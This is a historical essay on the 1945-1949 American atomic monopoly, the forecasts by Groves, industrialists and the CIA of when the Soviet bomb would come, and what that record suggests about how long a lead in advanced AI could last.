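# The end of the American atomic monopoly in 1949 and what it says about how long an AI lead could last

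## The American atomic monopoly and the question of a decisive lead

The American atomic monopoly was the period in which only the United States had atomic bombs. It began on 16 July 1945, when American scientists set off the first nuclear explosion in the New Mexico desert, and ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in Kazakhstan. It lasted 4 years, 1 month and 13 days. Most official forecasts had been for a longer monopoly. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, describes how American choices about diplomacy, troop deployments and demobilisation depended on how long the monopoly would last, which nobody knew.

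Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in the American atomic monopoly. Some writers on AI policy expect that whoever first builds systems far more capable than people will, for a time, hold an advantage comparable to sole possession of the bomb. How long that advantage would last is an open question. In the 1940s, officials and scientists wrote down estimates of how long the American monopoly would last, and the Soviet test in 1949 showed which estimates were wrong.

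### How an atomic bomb works

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered the process in uranium in December 1938. A neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, strikes a uranium nucleus and splits it into two roughly equal pieces. The pieces weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass appears as energy. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 1999), a short history for the US Department of Energy, explains that the split also releases neutrons, usually two. If these neutrons split further nuclei, a chain reaction follows. When every fission causes two more, the number doubles at each step, and about eighty doublings are enough to reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

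Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of one element with different numbers of neutrons. More than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction as uranium-235, about 0.7 per cent of the metal, does. A bomb needs a critical mass of uranium-235 or another material that can sustain the reaction. This is the smallest quantity in which the reaction keeps itself going, since too many neutrons escape through the surface of a smaller piece. The reaction must also work with fast neutrons, because one that relied on slow neutrons would blow the metal apart before much of it had split.

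One way to get bomb material is to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. The isotopes are chemically identical, so chemical processes can't separate them, and their weights differ by only about one part in eighty. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Americans repeatedly forced a uranium gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules pass through slightly more readily. They also used magnets to bend streams of charged uranium atoms, which pulls the lighter ones further off course. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) puts Oak Ridge at 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget.

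The plutonium route uses a reactor, in which a chain reaction runs at a steady, controlled rate. Its builders set lumps of natural uranium in a lattice inside a moderator, such as very pure graphite or heavy water, which slows the neutrons and makes them more likely to split the scarce uranium-235. Some neutrons enter uranium-238 instead and turn it, in two steps, into plutonium, a man-made element that fissions even more readily than uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can dissolve the used uranium and extract the plutonium, although the radiation forces them to work by remote control. The American reactors and extraction plants at Hanford, in Washington State, took 20 per cent of the budget. By Ord's estimate, the uranium bombs cost about three times as much as the plutonium bombs, and there were fewer of them.

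Plutonium is cheaper to make than enriched uranium but harder to explode. A uranium bomb can use a gun design, in which a charge fires one piece of metal down a barrel into another so that together they exceed the critical mass. Plutonium from a reactor always contains an impurity, plutonium-240, that starts the reaction too early, so a gun would produce a fizzle. The Americans instead used implosion, in which explosive charges, shaped to act as lenses, squeeze a plutonium core inward from all sides at once. Ord considers this step exceptionally difficult and thinks the Americans would probably have missed their wartime deadline without the expertise of John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

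### From the American effort to the Soviet test

The United States began work on the bomb slowly. President Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein wrote to him about a possible German bomb, but the government spent only about $15 million over the next three years. The MAUD report, a British study of July 1941, persuaded the leaders of American science that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. The government fully committed in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the project gained a high priority for scarce materials. Spending over the next three years was more than a hundred times that of the previous three. Ord gives a total of $1.83 billion, about 0.75% of a year's GDP, and a peak workforce of just over 125,000 in June 1944. Two-thirds of the money went on construction.

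The United States had a plutonium bomb and a uranium bomb ready within weeks of each other. It exploded a plutonium implosion device in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945. On 6 August an American aircraft dropped a uranium gun-type bomb on Hiroshima, killing about 70,000 people immediately, and the toll reached 140,000 within five months. The United States dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days after Hiroshima.

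Soviet physicists had followed the discovery of fission closely, and Soviet spies had reported on British and American work since 1941. But the wartime programme was small, with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. It expanded after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945 the Soviet leadership created a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, to build a bomb as fast as possible. Four years later, on 29 August 1949, its engineers exploded RDS-1, a plutonium implosion bomb close in design to the Nagasaki weapon. The Americans detected its radioactive debris in the air and named it Joe-1 after Stalin.

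These dates allow a small piece of arithmetic. The length of a monopoly is the time from the leader's success to the start of the rival's full effort, plus the time that the effort takes:

gap = (rival's start − leader's finish) + duration of the rival's effort

Here the first term was 35 days and the second was four years and nine days, so the Soviet crash programme took up almost the whole monopoly. That programme took longer than the American one, which needed about 34 months from September 1942 to Trinity. Gordin, who must be counting from an earlier start, gives the Americans three and a half years and adds that no later nuclear state has been quicker. The split between the two terms is rough, because work done before August 1945 shortened the second. In another case, a rival could already be at full effort when the leader succeeds, which would make the first term negative and shorten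 the gap.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Whether four years is a long lead depends on what the leader can do in that time. In the extreme case, the leader gains what is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) cites Bostrom and narrows the idea to having an effective countermeasure against every move an opponent could make.

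Either version sets a high standard. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, notes that such an advantage depends on the period, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. In August 1945 one American aircraft could destroy a city, and no other country could do the same in return. This alone does not settle whether the United States had a decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition.

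The term matters in practice because people now argue for policies that assume such an advantage is within reach. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI progress becomes explosive. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which opposes a race, quotes both men and says the case for racing assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage over states without it. The paper argues that the new system would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation for this to be true. If AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies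 of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain any such advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also rejects the racing strategy and lists unanswered questions about it, including how capable the system would need to be, whether other countries could still retaliate, and whether cyberattacks or mass persuasion would be enough.

Even a real advantage lasts only as long as the window, the time before a rival can match or deter the leader's new capability. The capability is seldom usable as force right away, because the leader needs build-up time to produce it in quantity, find ways to deliver it and decide what to do with it. If the window is shorter than the build-up time, the leader gains little from having been first. If the window is much longer, a government might reasonably expect to settle the world's affairs on its own terms, and its rivals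 would have good reason to race or to sabotage the project before it is finished.

A leader with no wish to dominate anyone also needs to know how long its lead will last. Ord is concerned with lead time as time to work on safety and control, which a developer with rivals close behind does not have. *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly*, a chapter in a history of nuclear strategy, observes that the United States could avoid hard choices about military policy while the monopoly lasted. A government that overestimates the length of its lead will put off such choices for too long.

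To estimate a window, an analyst has to forecast when the rival will succeed, and that forecast is only as good as the analyst's understanding of what is holding the rival up. Most large projects have a critical path, a chain of steps that sets the finishing date, and saving time on any other step does not bring that date forward. Once the analyst knows the path, they can ask how much time the rival saves on it through theft, the leader's publications and the rival's own research. They then have to compare the resulting window with the leader's build-up time and consider which uses politics would permit. The analyst has to do all this before applying any lessons to AI, where the materials, secrets and competitors are all different.

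### What one case can test

Ord, who has studied the bomb more closely than most people who compare it with AI, recommends reading its history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and warns against using it as a map. Governments built the bomb in secret as a weapon during a total war, whereas companies and universities may develop the next transformative technology. Even under identical conditions, he adds, a process this complex and dependent on chance might not turn out the same way twice. Writing in 2022, he also hoped that new technologies would escape the arms-race dynamic, but that contrast has weakened now that Aschenbrenner and Amodei have proposed something close to an arms race.

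Within those limits, the case is good evidence about forecasting methods. The predictions survive with their dates and often their reasons, and the exact day the monopoly ended is known. Conditions for forecasting were also favourable. As Gordin notes, the Americans had to consider only one adversary and one technology, and they already knew the technology's details, so their task was much easier than predicting advanced AI. If a method failed under those conditions, the failure should be explained before anyone relies on the method under worse ones, although a single failure is not enough to estimate an error rate.

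The case is also good evidence of how a rival can close a gap. One well-documented theft is enough to refute the claim that, as a general rule, strict secrecy will keep a rival from getting a design. The case does not establish how much theft or any other route would contribute in another race.

The four-year American monopoly does not establish a general rule about how long leads last, and it was not typical even of nuclear technology. On Ord's dates, Britain followed the United States to the fission bomb after 7 years, France after 15 and China after 19. The Soviet Union was one year behind on the hydrogen bomb if its 1953 test counts, and three years behind if only its first true fusion weapon, in 1955, counts. The causes are also hard to separate. Gordin gives great weight to Stalin, who could force an impoverished country to put the bomb ahead of everything else, but there is no way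 to test how much difference that made. There is more evidence about which technical steps were hard, because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted a bomb and had trouble with different steps.

The start and end of an AI lead may also be harder to date. Trinity and RDS-1 give the atomic monopoly two exact dates, and an atomic explosion leaves traces that other countries can collect. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay from the US Military Academy at West Point, predicts nothing equivalent for superintelligence. It argues that rivals may be unable to tell when one of them has crossed the threshold, and may recognize it only slowly and in stages. A claim about the length of an AI lead therefore means little until its author has named the capability that starts the lead and the one that ends it. Forecasters in the 1940s had a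 much clearer event to predict, yet Gordin finds that most were vague about whether they meant a working reactor, a first test, a stockpile or a bomber that could reach America.

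## Forecasts made in 1945: from three years to twenty

American forecasters in 1944 and 1945 knew very little about the Soviet bomb programme, so they reasoned from the American one. Some asked what a capable country would need to know to repeat it, and most of them estimated two to five years. Others asked what the country's industry would need to build, and their estimates ran from three years to twenty. General Groves, who had directed the American project, settled on twenty.

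### What a rival would need to know

Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science agency, and James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser on the bomb, made one of the earliest forecasts. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, they told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years. Bush suspected that President Roosevelt wanted Britain and America to keep the bomb to themselves after the war, and feared this would provoke the Soviet Union into an extraordinary effort to build its own. *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 newspaper report, dates the Bush-Conant memorandum to 30 September 1944, more than nine months before the Trinity test. *Biological Warfare* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, says the two men also warned Stimson that secrecy would not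 be a long-term solution. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international body with access to every atomic laboratory and plant.

After Hiroshima, a group of American scientists explained such short forecasts more fully in a statement quoted in Time's *International*. They argued that the most important secret had been that a bomb was possible at all. The Smyth Report, the official American account of the project, had then described the routes to building one. A technically trained staff could follow any of these routes and discover, step by step, what the Americans had discovered. Since the United States had taken three years to get from the laboratory to the battlefield, they expected other countries to need two to five.

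Irving Langmuir, a Nobel Prize-winning scientist at General Electric, had seen some Soviet science on a visit to the Soviet Union in the summer of 1945. Time's *Science* reported in 1946 that he thought the Russians might have a bomb in three years, because they had excellent scientists and valued science highly. Langmuir had also told a Senate committee that secrecy would not save the United States. According to Time, he pointed out that Britain and Russia had already announced atomic programmes and that France, Switzerland and Sweden had the necessary technical skills.

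None of these forecasters had a way to estimate how fast the Soviet Union could build reactors and plants. "Two to five years" is essentially the time the Americans took, with a margin on each side, and it holds only if the rival builds about as fast as the leader did. A forecast that ignores construction can be far too low. In the autumn of 1945 the press reported that the physicist Mark Oliphant, who worked in Britain, thought any nation could have the bomb within six months. Groves correctly called this an absolute impossibility when the report came up at the hearings of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945).

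### What its industry would need to build

Groves began asking American companies about Soviet industry before the war ended. The first reply described in Houghton (2014), a historian's account in *(W)Archives* of the surviving records, came from G. W. Read of DuPont. Read was a senior official at the chemical company, which ran the Hanford plutonium works. Groves called him on 21 May 1945 and asked how long the Soviets would need to build a plant like Hanford. DuPont had once built an ammonia plant in Moscow, and Read remembered Soviet mechanics so bad that they let the machinery "pound itself to death". He said the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plant like Hanford, even with exact blueprints.

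Four heads of industry gave more careful answers on 1 June 1945. They spoke to the Interim Committee, a group of officials that Stimson had formed to advise on the use of the bomb and on policy after the war. Houghton takes their estimates from the minutes:

- Walter Carpenter, the president of DuPont, said the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, and he assumed that they already had the basic plans. DuPont had relied on 10,000 to 15,000 other companies to finish on time.
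- George Bucher, the president of Westinghouse, discussed the electromagnetic plant, which separates uranium with magnets. With captured German scientists and technicians, the Soviets might have a pilot plant in nine months, but they would need at least three years to get a full plant working.
- James Rafferty, a vice president of Union Carbide, put gaseous diffusion, the porous-barrier method, at ten years or more without American knowledge. Developing the barrier alone would take five. The plant at Oak Ridge used over five million of them.
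- James White, the president of Tennessee Eastman, offered no date. His plant needed special ceramics, vacuum tubes and stainless steels, and he doubted that the Soviets could make equipment with enough precision.

Gosling reports that this meeting further convinced the committee that the United States was three to ten years ahead in production facilities. Groves, who also attended, left more confident in his own estimate of twenty years, although nobody at the meeting is on record as giving a figure that high.

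He defended that estimate before the Senate committee on 29 November 1945. He thought a foreign country that made a serious effort could catch up on the fundamental science in about two years, but that the plants would take far longer. A country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years to produce a bomb, "more likely the latter". With a great deal of open help from the United States and Britain, and from Switzerland, which made precision machinery, it would need five to seven years, probably seven.

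Groves supported these figures with a long list of what the American project had required. At least half of Hanford's subcontractors had needed some special know-how, and a few of these skills had taken American industry more than 18 months to learn. Competent managers were even harder to find, and a country would have to train them for years before it could run such plants. When a senator raised forced labour, Groves answered that it was useless for anything beyond plain physical work, because one man could turn a valve and ruin a process without anyone noticing. He cited American prisoners of war who had sabotaged a Japanese machine shop.

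Brien McMahon, the committee's chairman, asked whether this was a guess. Groves agreed that it was, and conceded that he had even less to go on for countries with "a wall around them". But he thought he might have guessed too low. People who had been in some of these countries had told him that nobody there would have the courage to make the mistakes such a project requires, so the true figure might be 40 or 50 years.

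In June 1948, 14 months before the Soviet test, Groves repeated the argument in the *Saturday Evening Post*. He wrote that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb in less than a decade even if the United States had sent it the complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. He added that the gaseous diffusion plant alone required 12,000 construction drawings, and that the Oak Ridge drawings together would weigh more than 230 tons.

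### How the forecasts compare with August 1949

Besides a clear target, a forecast of "four years" needs a base date to count from. In the table, each forecast runs from the day it was made, unless another base date is given.

| Forecast | What it covered | Implied date | Compared with the test of 29 August 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, 30 September 1944 | A Soviet bomb in 3 to 4 years | September 1947 to September 1948 | 11 to 23 months too early |
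| Carpenter, 1 June 1945 | A plant like Hanford in at least 4 or 5 years, with basic plans | June 1949 or June 1950 at the earliest | Somewhat too late |
| Bucher, 1 June 1945 | A full electromagnetic plant in at least 3 years, with German help | June 1948 at the earliest | Consistent, but for a different route |
| Rafferty, 1 June 1945 | A gaseous diffusion plant in at least 10 years | June 1955 at the earliest | Nearly 6 years too late if read as a date for the bomb |
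| Interim Committee, June 1945 | An American lead of 3 to 10 years in production facilities | June 1948 to June 1955 | Range includes the test |
| Scientists' statement, 1945 | A bomb in other countries in 2 to 5 years | 1947 to 1950 | Range includes the test |
| Conant, November 1945 | Enough Soviet bombs for a major blow in 5 to 15 years | November 1950 to November 1960 | A first test cannot settle it |
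| Groves, November 1945 | A bomb in 15 to 20 years, in secrecy | November 1960 to November 1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Groves, November 1945 | A bomb in 5 to 7 years, with open foreign help | November 1950 to November 1952 | 1 to 3 years too late |
| Langmuir, 1946 | A Soviet bomb in perhaps 3 years | 1949 | Right year |
| Groves, June 1948 | No bomb within 10 years of Japan's surrender, even with blueprints | August 1955 at the earliest | At least 6 years too late |

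Counted from the day of their memorandum in September 1944, Bush and Conant's forecast of three or four years for the American lead looks up to two years too short. But the Soviet Union did not begin its full effort until 20 August 1945, and four years from then ends nine days before its test in August 1949. The forecast also depends on what the Soviets were expected to achieve. The Department of Energy's summary refers to a Soviet bomb, which the United States itself did not yet have in September 1944. If Bush and Conant meant the time needed to reach the American position of that month, the Soviets would still have needed more time to build a bomb. Adding the nine and a half months that the Americans took to get from there to Trinity moves the forecast to between July 1948 and July 1949.

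Conant's later estimates show the effect of changing what is being forecast. The Harvard Crimson's *Conant Denies Possibilities Of Atomic Bomb Defense* (1945) reported a speech in which he said that Russia, without American knowledge, would need five to fifteen years to make enough bombs for a major blow. His earlier figure of three or four years could also be right, because a stockpile takes longer to build than a first bomb. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Conant Raps Atom Secrecy* (1945), he again said five to fifteen years when Senator Fulbright asked how far ahead the United States was in research on the bomb. A listener could easily have taken all three estimates as answers to the same question.

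The forecasters who reasoned from knowledge came closer to the actual date, but this does not prove that their reasoning was sound. They expected other countries to rediscover what the Americans had found, whereas the Soviet Union also used stolen information. If the theft saved much time, their estimates were too short for a country working alone, and they were right partly by luck. Their range of 1947 to 1950 was also too wide to be of much use to an official planning the 1947 defence budget.

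Policy preferences may have influenced the forecasts on both sides. Bush and Conant wanted international control, and the case for it was stronger if the monopoly would be short. Groves believed that sole possession of the bomb would give the United States a long-term military and diplomatic advantage, which required the monopoly to last. Both forecasts supported policies their authors already favoured, though there is no proof that either side adjusted its numbers to fit.

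### Why the industrial forecasts were too long

Houghton blames Groves's error on mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will use one's own methods. Groves was right when he told the senators that nobody had a better basis for a guess about "what it took us", but his knowledge was about the United States. The number of subcontractors at Hanford reflects how American industry divides up a large job under wartime pressure. A state that owns its factories might make the same parts in fewer places or do without some of them, and the weight of the drawings doesn't show which parts a second builder would need.

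The most costly mistake was to give so much weight to the hardest route. A country that wants a first bomb needs only one source of material, so the time it needs is the shortest of the times for the available routes:

time to first bomb = shortest of (time by plutonium, time by electromagnetic separation, time by gaseous diffusion)

Each of these times must cover building the plant, producing the material and making the bomb. The industrialists had estimated how long the plants would take. Bucher's minimum was three years for the electromagnetic plant and Carpenter's was four or five for the plutonium plant, which put the earliest dates between June 1948 and June 1950. Rafferty's ten years for the gaseous diffusion plant should have made no difference unless both of the other routes failed. But the Interim Committee's range of three to ten years ran from the industrialists' lowest figure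 to their highest, as if a slow route could delay a country that had taken a faster one. In 1948 Groves similarly used the drawings for the gaseous diffusion plant to show how hard a bomb would be, but the first Soviet bomb, RDS-1, used plutonium.

Groves had the facts he needed to avoid this mistake. He wrote to Stimson in *Atomic Fission Bombs*, a memorandum of 23 April (Groves, 1945), that any one of three methods of separating uranium could do the job alone. The Americans had decided to build three major plants, two for uranium and one for plutonium, because they expected at least one method to fail. A rival starting in August 1945 did not have to guard against failure in the same way, because it could learn that the main methods had worked.

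McMahon came close to this point at the hearings. Groves had said that the United States could repeat its project in about two years without its existing plants or experimental notes. McMahon asked whether it could go faster by using only the best process and ignoring safety. Groves replied that building only one process would take longer, three years or perhaps four, and declined to explain why in public. He may have been thinking of Oak Ridge, where the output of some plants fed another. If Americans needed three or four years with one process, a forecast of 15 to 20 years for a foreign country implied that it would be roughly four to seven times slower. The Soviet Union took four years from August 1945, with the help of its spies.

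Most of that multiplier came from a low opinion of Soviet workers and managers. Read's evidence came from one ammonia plant, but many of his listeners were already inclined to agree. President Truman thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement, and when they did, he wondered aloud how "those Asiatics" had managed it. Unskilled mechanics at an ordinary factory are weak evidence about a project to which a dictator can assign the best people in the country. A forecaster needs to know how good the country's best few thousand people are and whether the government will move them from other work to the project.

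Groves also misjudged how hard his rivals were trying. He told the senators that, as far as he knew, no country was pursuing the bomb with anything like American vigour and that others were "still talking and still working in their laboratories". The Soviet leadership had set up its crash programme three months earlier. He considered a country working alone in secret and a country with open foreign help, but not a secret programme that used stolen information. Yet he had told Stimson in his April memorandum that the Soviets had been trying since early 1943 to get details of the project through espionage.

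The industrialists deserve more credit than Groves's conclusion suggests. Carpenter's minimum was too long. It implied a plant finished in June 1949, which could not have supplied a bomb that August because a reactor must run for about three months before its fuel is ready for chemical separation. But he was much closer than Groves, and he had said that his figure assumed the basic plans. Bucher was closer still on time, although the Soviets got the material for their first bomb by another method. Both men had limited their estimates to the plants they knew. Groves was right that making the material was harder than designing the bomb, so the industrialists' estimates at least covered the harder part.

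Industrial strength was a better guide to how many bombs each side could make. The *Franck Report*, written by Manhattan Project scientists in June 1945, conceded that the United States had more industry, more skilled labour and more experienced managers. But it argued that these advantages could provide only a larger number of bigger and better bombs, which would not make the country safe from sudden attack. Under questioning, Groves accepted much the same point, that being a few steps ahead would do no good if the rival was close behind and had enough bombs.

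## Intelligence estimates of 1946 to 1949 and the detection of the test

The forecasters of 1945 knew almost nothing about the Soviet programme. Over the next four years, American intelligence officers learned a good deal about it from defectors, intercepted letters and shipping papers, and they revised the official estimate several times. Steury (2005), a member of the CIA's history staff, finds in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the estimates became more precise but less accurate.

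### The estimates in order

The Office of Reports and Estimates, part of the Central Intelligence Group that became the CIA the following year, issued the first estimate on 31 October 1946. In one paragraph of a paper on several Soviet weapons, the office's analysts wrote that the Soviet Union would probably bring a bomb to the production stage between 1950 and 1953 and could have a stockpile by 1956. They warned that any such estimate was "at best educated guesswork".

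In early 1947 the office took over the Foreign Intelligence Section, the small staff that had followed foreign atomic work for Groves. On 1 June 1947 its analysts considered the worst case, in which Soviet work from then on went as fast as American work had. They gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb. On 15 December 1947 the CIA told a group of senators that the Soviets almost certainly could not produce a bomb before 1951 and that it was doubtful they could before 1953. It declined to give a probable date.

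In 1948, CIA director Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter sent President Truman a memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. He wrote that a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 but that the most probable date was mid-1953. A joint committee of the State Department, the three armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA repeated both dates on 1 July 1949, as did a CIA report on 24 August, five days before the Soviet test. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee had forecast in July 1948 that the Soviets would have a bomb by January 1951.

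The table shows how far each estimated date was from the test on 29 August 1949. Years are counted from 1 January, except where a year ends a range, and "mid-1950" is taken as 1 July.

| Date of the estimate | Forecast | Time left until the test | How late the forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 34 months | 4 to 52 months |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 at the earliest | 27 months | 4 months |
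| 15 December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, doubtful before 1953 | 20 months | 16 months and 40 months |
| 6 July 1948 | Possible by mid-1950, most probably mid-1953 | 14 months | 10 months and 46 months |
| 23 July 1948 (British) | By January 1951 | 13 months | 16 months |
| 1 July 1949 | Possible by mid-1950, most probably mid-1953 | 2 months | 10 months and 46 months |
| 24 August 1949 | The same | 5 days | 10 months and 46 months |

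In July 1948 analysts put the most probable date of the Soviet test 60 months away, but the test came in 14. The middle of the 1946 range had been about 62 months away when it was written, so after 20 months the expected wait was still about five years. A forecast can reasonably slip like this if the rival is making no progress, and the CIA had some reason to think the Soviets were making none. Hillenkoetter told Truman that in the summer of 1947 "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress. But a dictator unhappy with a project may also give it more men and money, so the report could equally have supported an earlier date.

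The worst-case date in the June 1947 estimate was only four months too late, which is close for a forecast made more than two years ahead. Even so, the Soviet bomb arrived before the date analysts had called an absolute limit, so at least one of the assumptions behind that limit must have been wrong.

After the test, Hillenkoetter defended the record by pointing to the earlier of his two dates. Burr (2009), editor of a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents on the test, quotes his testimony to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 17 October 1949. Hillenkoetter said the estimate had been off by "a few months" and that he did not think "we were taken by surprise". Senator McMahon, who had questioned Groves in 1945 and now chaired the committee, responded by reading out the estimate of mid-1953. Senator Eugene Millikin called the estimate a "very bad mis-estimate".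 Representative Chet Holifield was more forgiving and said nobody could order intelligence out of Russia the way one orders groceries.

The test came ten months before mid-1950, the earlier of the two dates, which is more than "a few months." More importantly, Hillenkoetter had told the president that mid-1950 was only remotely possible, so an official who took that advice seriously would have planned for 1953. An agency that gives two dates three years apart, with no probability on either, can claim partial success if the event falls anywhere between them.

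### How the analysts reached 1950 and 1953

Most of the analysts were physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project. They had hoped to follow Soviet work through scientific papers, but Soviet secrecy soon made this impossible. By March 1948 CIA officers abroad were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the country. The analysts therefore looked for a limit on the programme's pace that they could measure from outside.

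The analysts focused on uranium ore, using prewar geological surveys to estimate how much the Soviets could mine. The United States had nearly all the known high-grade ore, which contains at least 50 per cent uranium, and together with Britain it had bought up foreign supplies to keep them from the Soviet Union. The Soviets often had to use ore with only 1 or 2 per cent. Western governments also restricted exports of uranium-processing equipment, and in March 1948 the analysts judged that a shortage of laboratory equipment was holding back Soviet plants too.

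For the timetable they used the American project. Henry Lowenhaupt, a chemist in the Foreign Intelligence Section, later described its methods. According to Lowenhaupt, in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, an article for a classified CIA journal, the section's engineering officers habitually worked out the minimum time for a task and then estimated how far it would slip. The CIA's dates fit a simple sum of this kind:

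most probable date = start of the first Soviet reactor + American time from first reactor to bomb + expected delay

The Americans started their first reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later, in July 1945. In June 1947 the analysts thought the Soviets had, at best, a small pilot reactor of the same kind. Adding 31 months gives January 1950, the earliest date in their June report. They later assumed that the pilot reactor had started in the middle or later part of 1947, so the earliest date moved to the first half of 1950. Their most probable date, mid-1953, allowed three more years for delays. Steury thinks the analysts' confidence in the trade restrictions probably explains most of this allowance.

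The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, as Lowenhaupt learned from a Soviet book two decades later. The test came 32 months after the reactor started, so the American interval was right to within about a month. On this reading, about 36 months of the 46-month error were an allowance for delay that the Soviets did not need, and the other ten came almost entirely from dating the reactor too late.

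Steury argues that American experience was not a valid timetable for the Soviets, who could draw on published information, espionage and German specialists, and knew that a bomb would work. The objection is fair, but the American interval proved to be the most accurate number in the calculation. This may have been partly luck, because the Soviets had help that the Americans had lacked but much poorer ore, and the two could have roughly cancelled out. Groves had gone far wrong by applying mirror-imaging to the whole of Soviet industry, but it did much less harm when the analysts applied it only to the step from a running reactor to a bomb, which both countries had to complete. The analysts' larger mistake was to assume a shortage and allow three years for it.

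### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The analysts had good evidence against the shortage. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, a large chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany, came forward in Berlin and reported that the plant had begun to make 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Trucks took it away every afternoon for shipment to the Soviet Union. He believed the calcium was a "slowing agent" for atomic explosives, but the Foreign Intelligence Section knew a more likely use. During the war the German atomic project had used calcium to turn uranium oxide into uranium metal, which a reactor needs as fuel. Nikolaus Riehl, the chemist who had led that work, had since gone to the Soviet Union with his team.

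By mid-January 1947 the section had confirmed the report and learned the full size of the order. The Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, and they wanted it distilled, which made it exceptionally pure. The section then checked whether ordinary industry could explain so much calcium:

- Bitterfeld's wartime customers had bought about 5 tons a month for radio tubes, at only 95 per cent purity. German railways had used another 20 tons a month of calcium alloys in bearings, which did not need pure metal.
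- American firms made only three to five tons a year for non-atomic purposes.
- Frank Spedding, an expert on uranium metal at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, explained that calcium for reactor fuel had to be distilled. Tiny amounts of boron and some other elements absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction.
- Spedding later analysed samples of the Bitterfeld calcium that a source had given to American intelligence officers in Berlin. The distilled calcium met American standards for atomic work.

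The section also found out where the calcium was going. A CIA source at Bitterfeld supplied the shipping papers for three rail cars that had left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow. A German scientist who had gone there for a job interview had already told the Americans that Riehl was producing uranium at Elektrostal in quantity. British intelligence had learned that a ten-ton car of uranium ore was scheduled to go there from Czechoslovakia every ten days. Lowenhaupt writes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that the shipping papers proved Elektrostal had a uranium factory and forced the conclusion that the Soviets were at least trying to build a large reactor to make plutonium.

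Thirty tons of calcium a month was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. In their report of 1 June 1947, the analysts took this as a sign that the Soviets were building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, about the same as two of the American reactors at Hanford. But they estimated that the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and reserves of another 2,200 tons. At 60 tons a month, the oxide in hand would have lasted less than nine months. They concluded that the available ore could not support a project of this size and that the programme was "not proceeding well".

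American analysts had two estimates of how much uranium the Soviets would have, and the two did not match. One was based on the calcium the Soviets were buying that month, and the other on surveys made years earlier, before anyone had much reason to look for uranium. Soviet planners knew their own ore supply far better than anyone in Washington did, and they were unlikely to order calcium for uranium they did not expect to have. Lowenhaupt, who had worked on the problem, later wrote that no one had considered that the Soviets might be planning with full information and that the American ore estimate might be too low, an oversight he called hubris.

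There was a case for caution, because the calcium orders showed only how much uranium metal the Soviets wanted to be able to make, and a plant can stand idle or start late. The orders also made the first reactor seem larger than it was. Lowenhaupt reports that American intelligence learned in 1956 that it had been a 100-megawatt reactor, not the 250-megawatt model the analysts had in mind. Although the orders could not have revealed the month of the test, they gave the analysts a strong reason to doubt the ore estimate and put more weight on the earlier dates in their range.

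In the July 1948 memorandum to Truman, Hillenkoetter reported that the CIA had underestimated Soviet ore reserves, based on further work by geologists and new information from the field. He raised his estimate of the number of bombs the Soviets might have by 1955 to a maximum of 20 if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950, but he did not change either date. If the CIA expected a long delay because the Soviets were short of ore, it should have expected a shorter one after finding that they had more.

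The calcium and ore estimates still disagreed in mid-1949. By then Bitterfeld had delivered 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal. The ore estimate implied a probable 850 tons and a maximum of 1,320. The analysts used the ore estimate and assumed one Hanford-type reactor, although the calcium suggested two.

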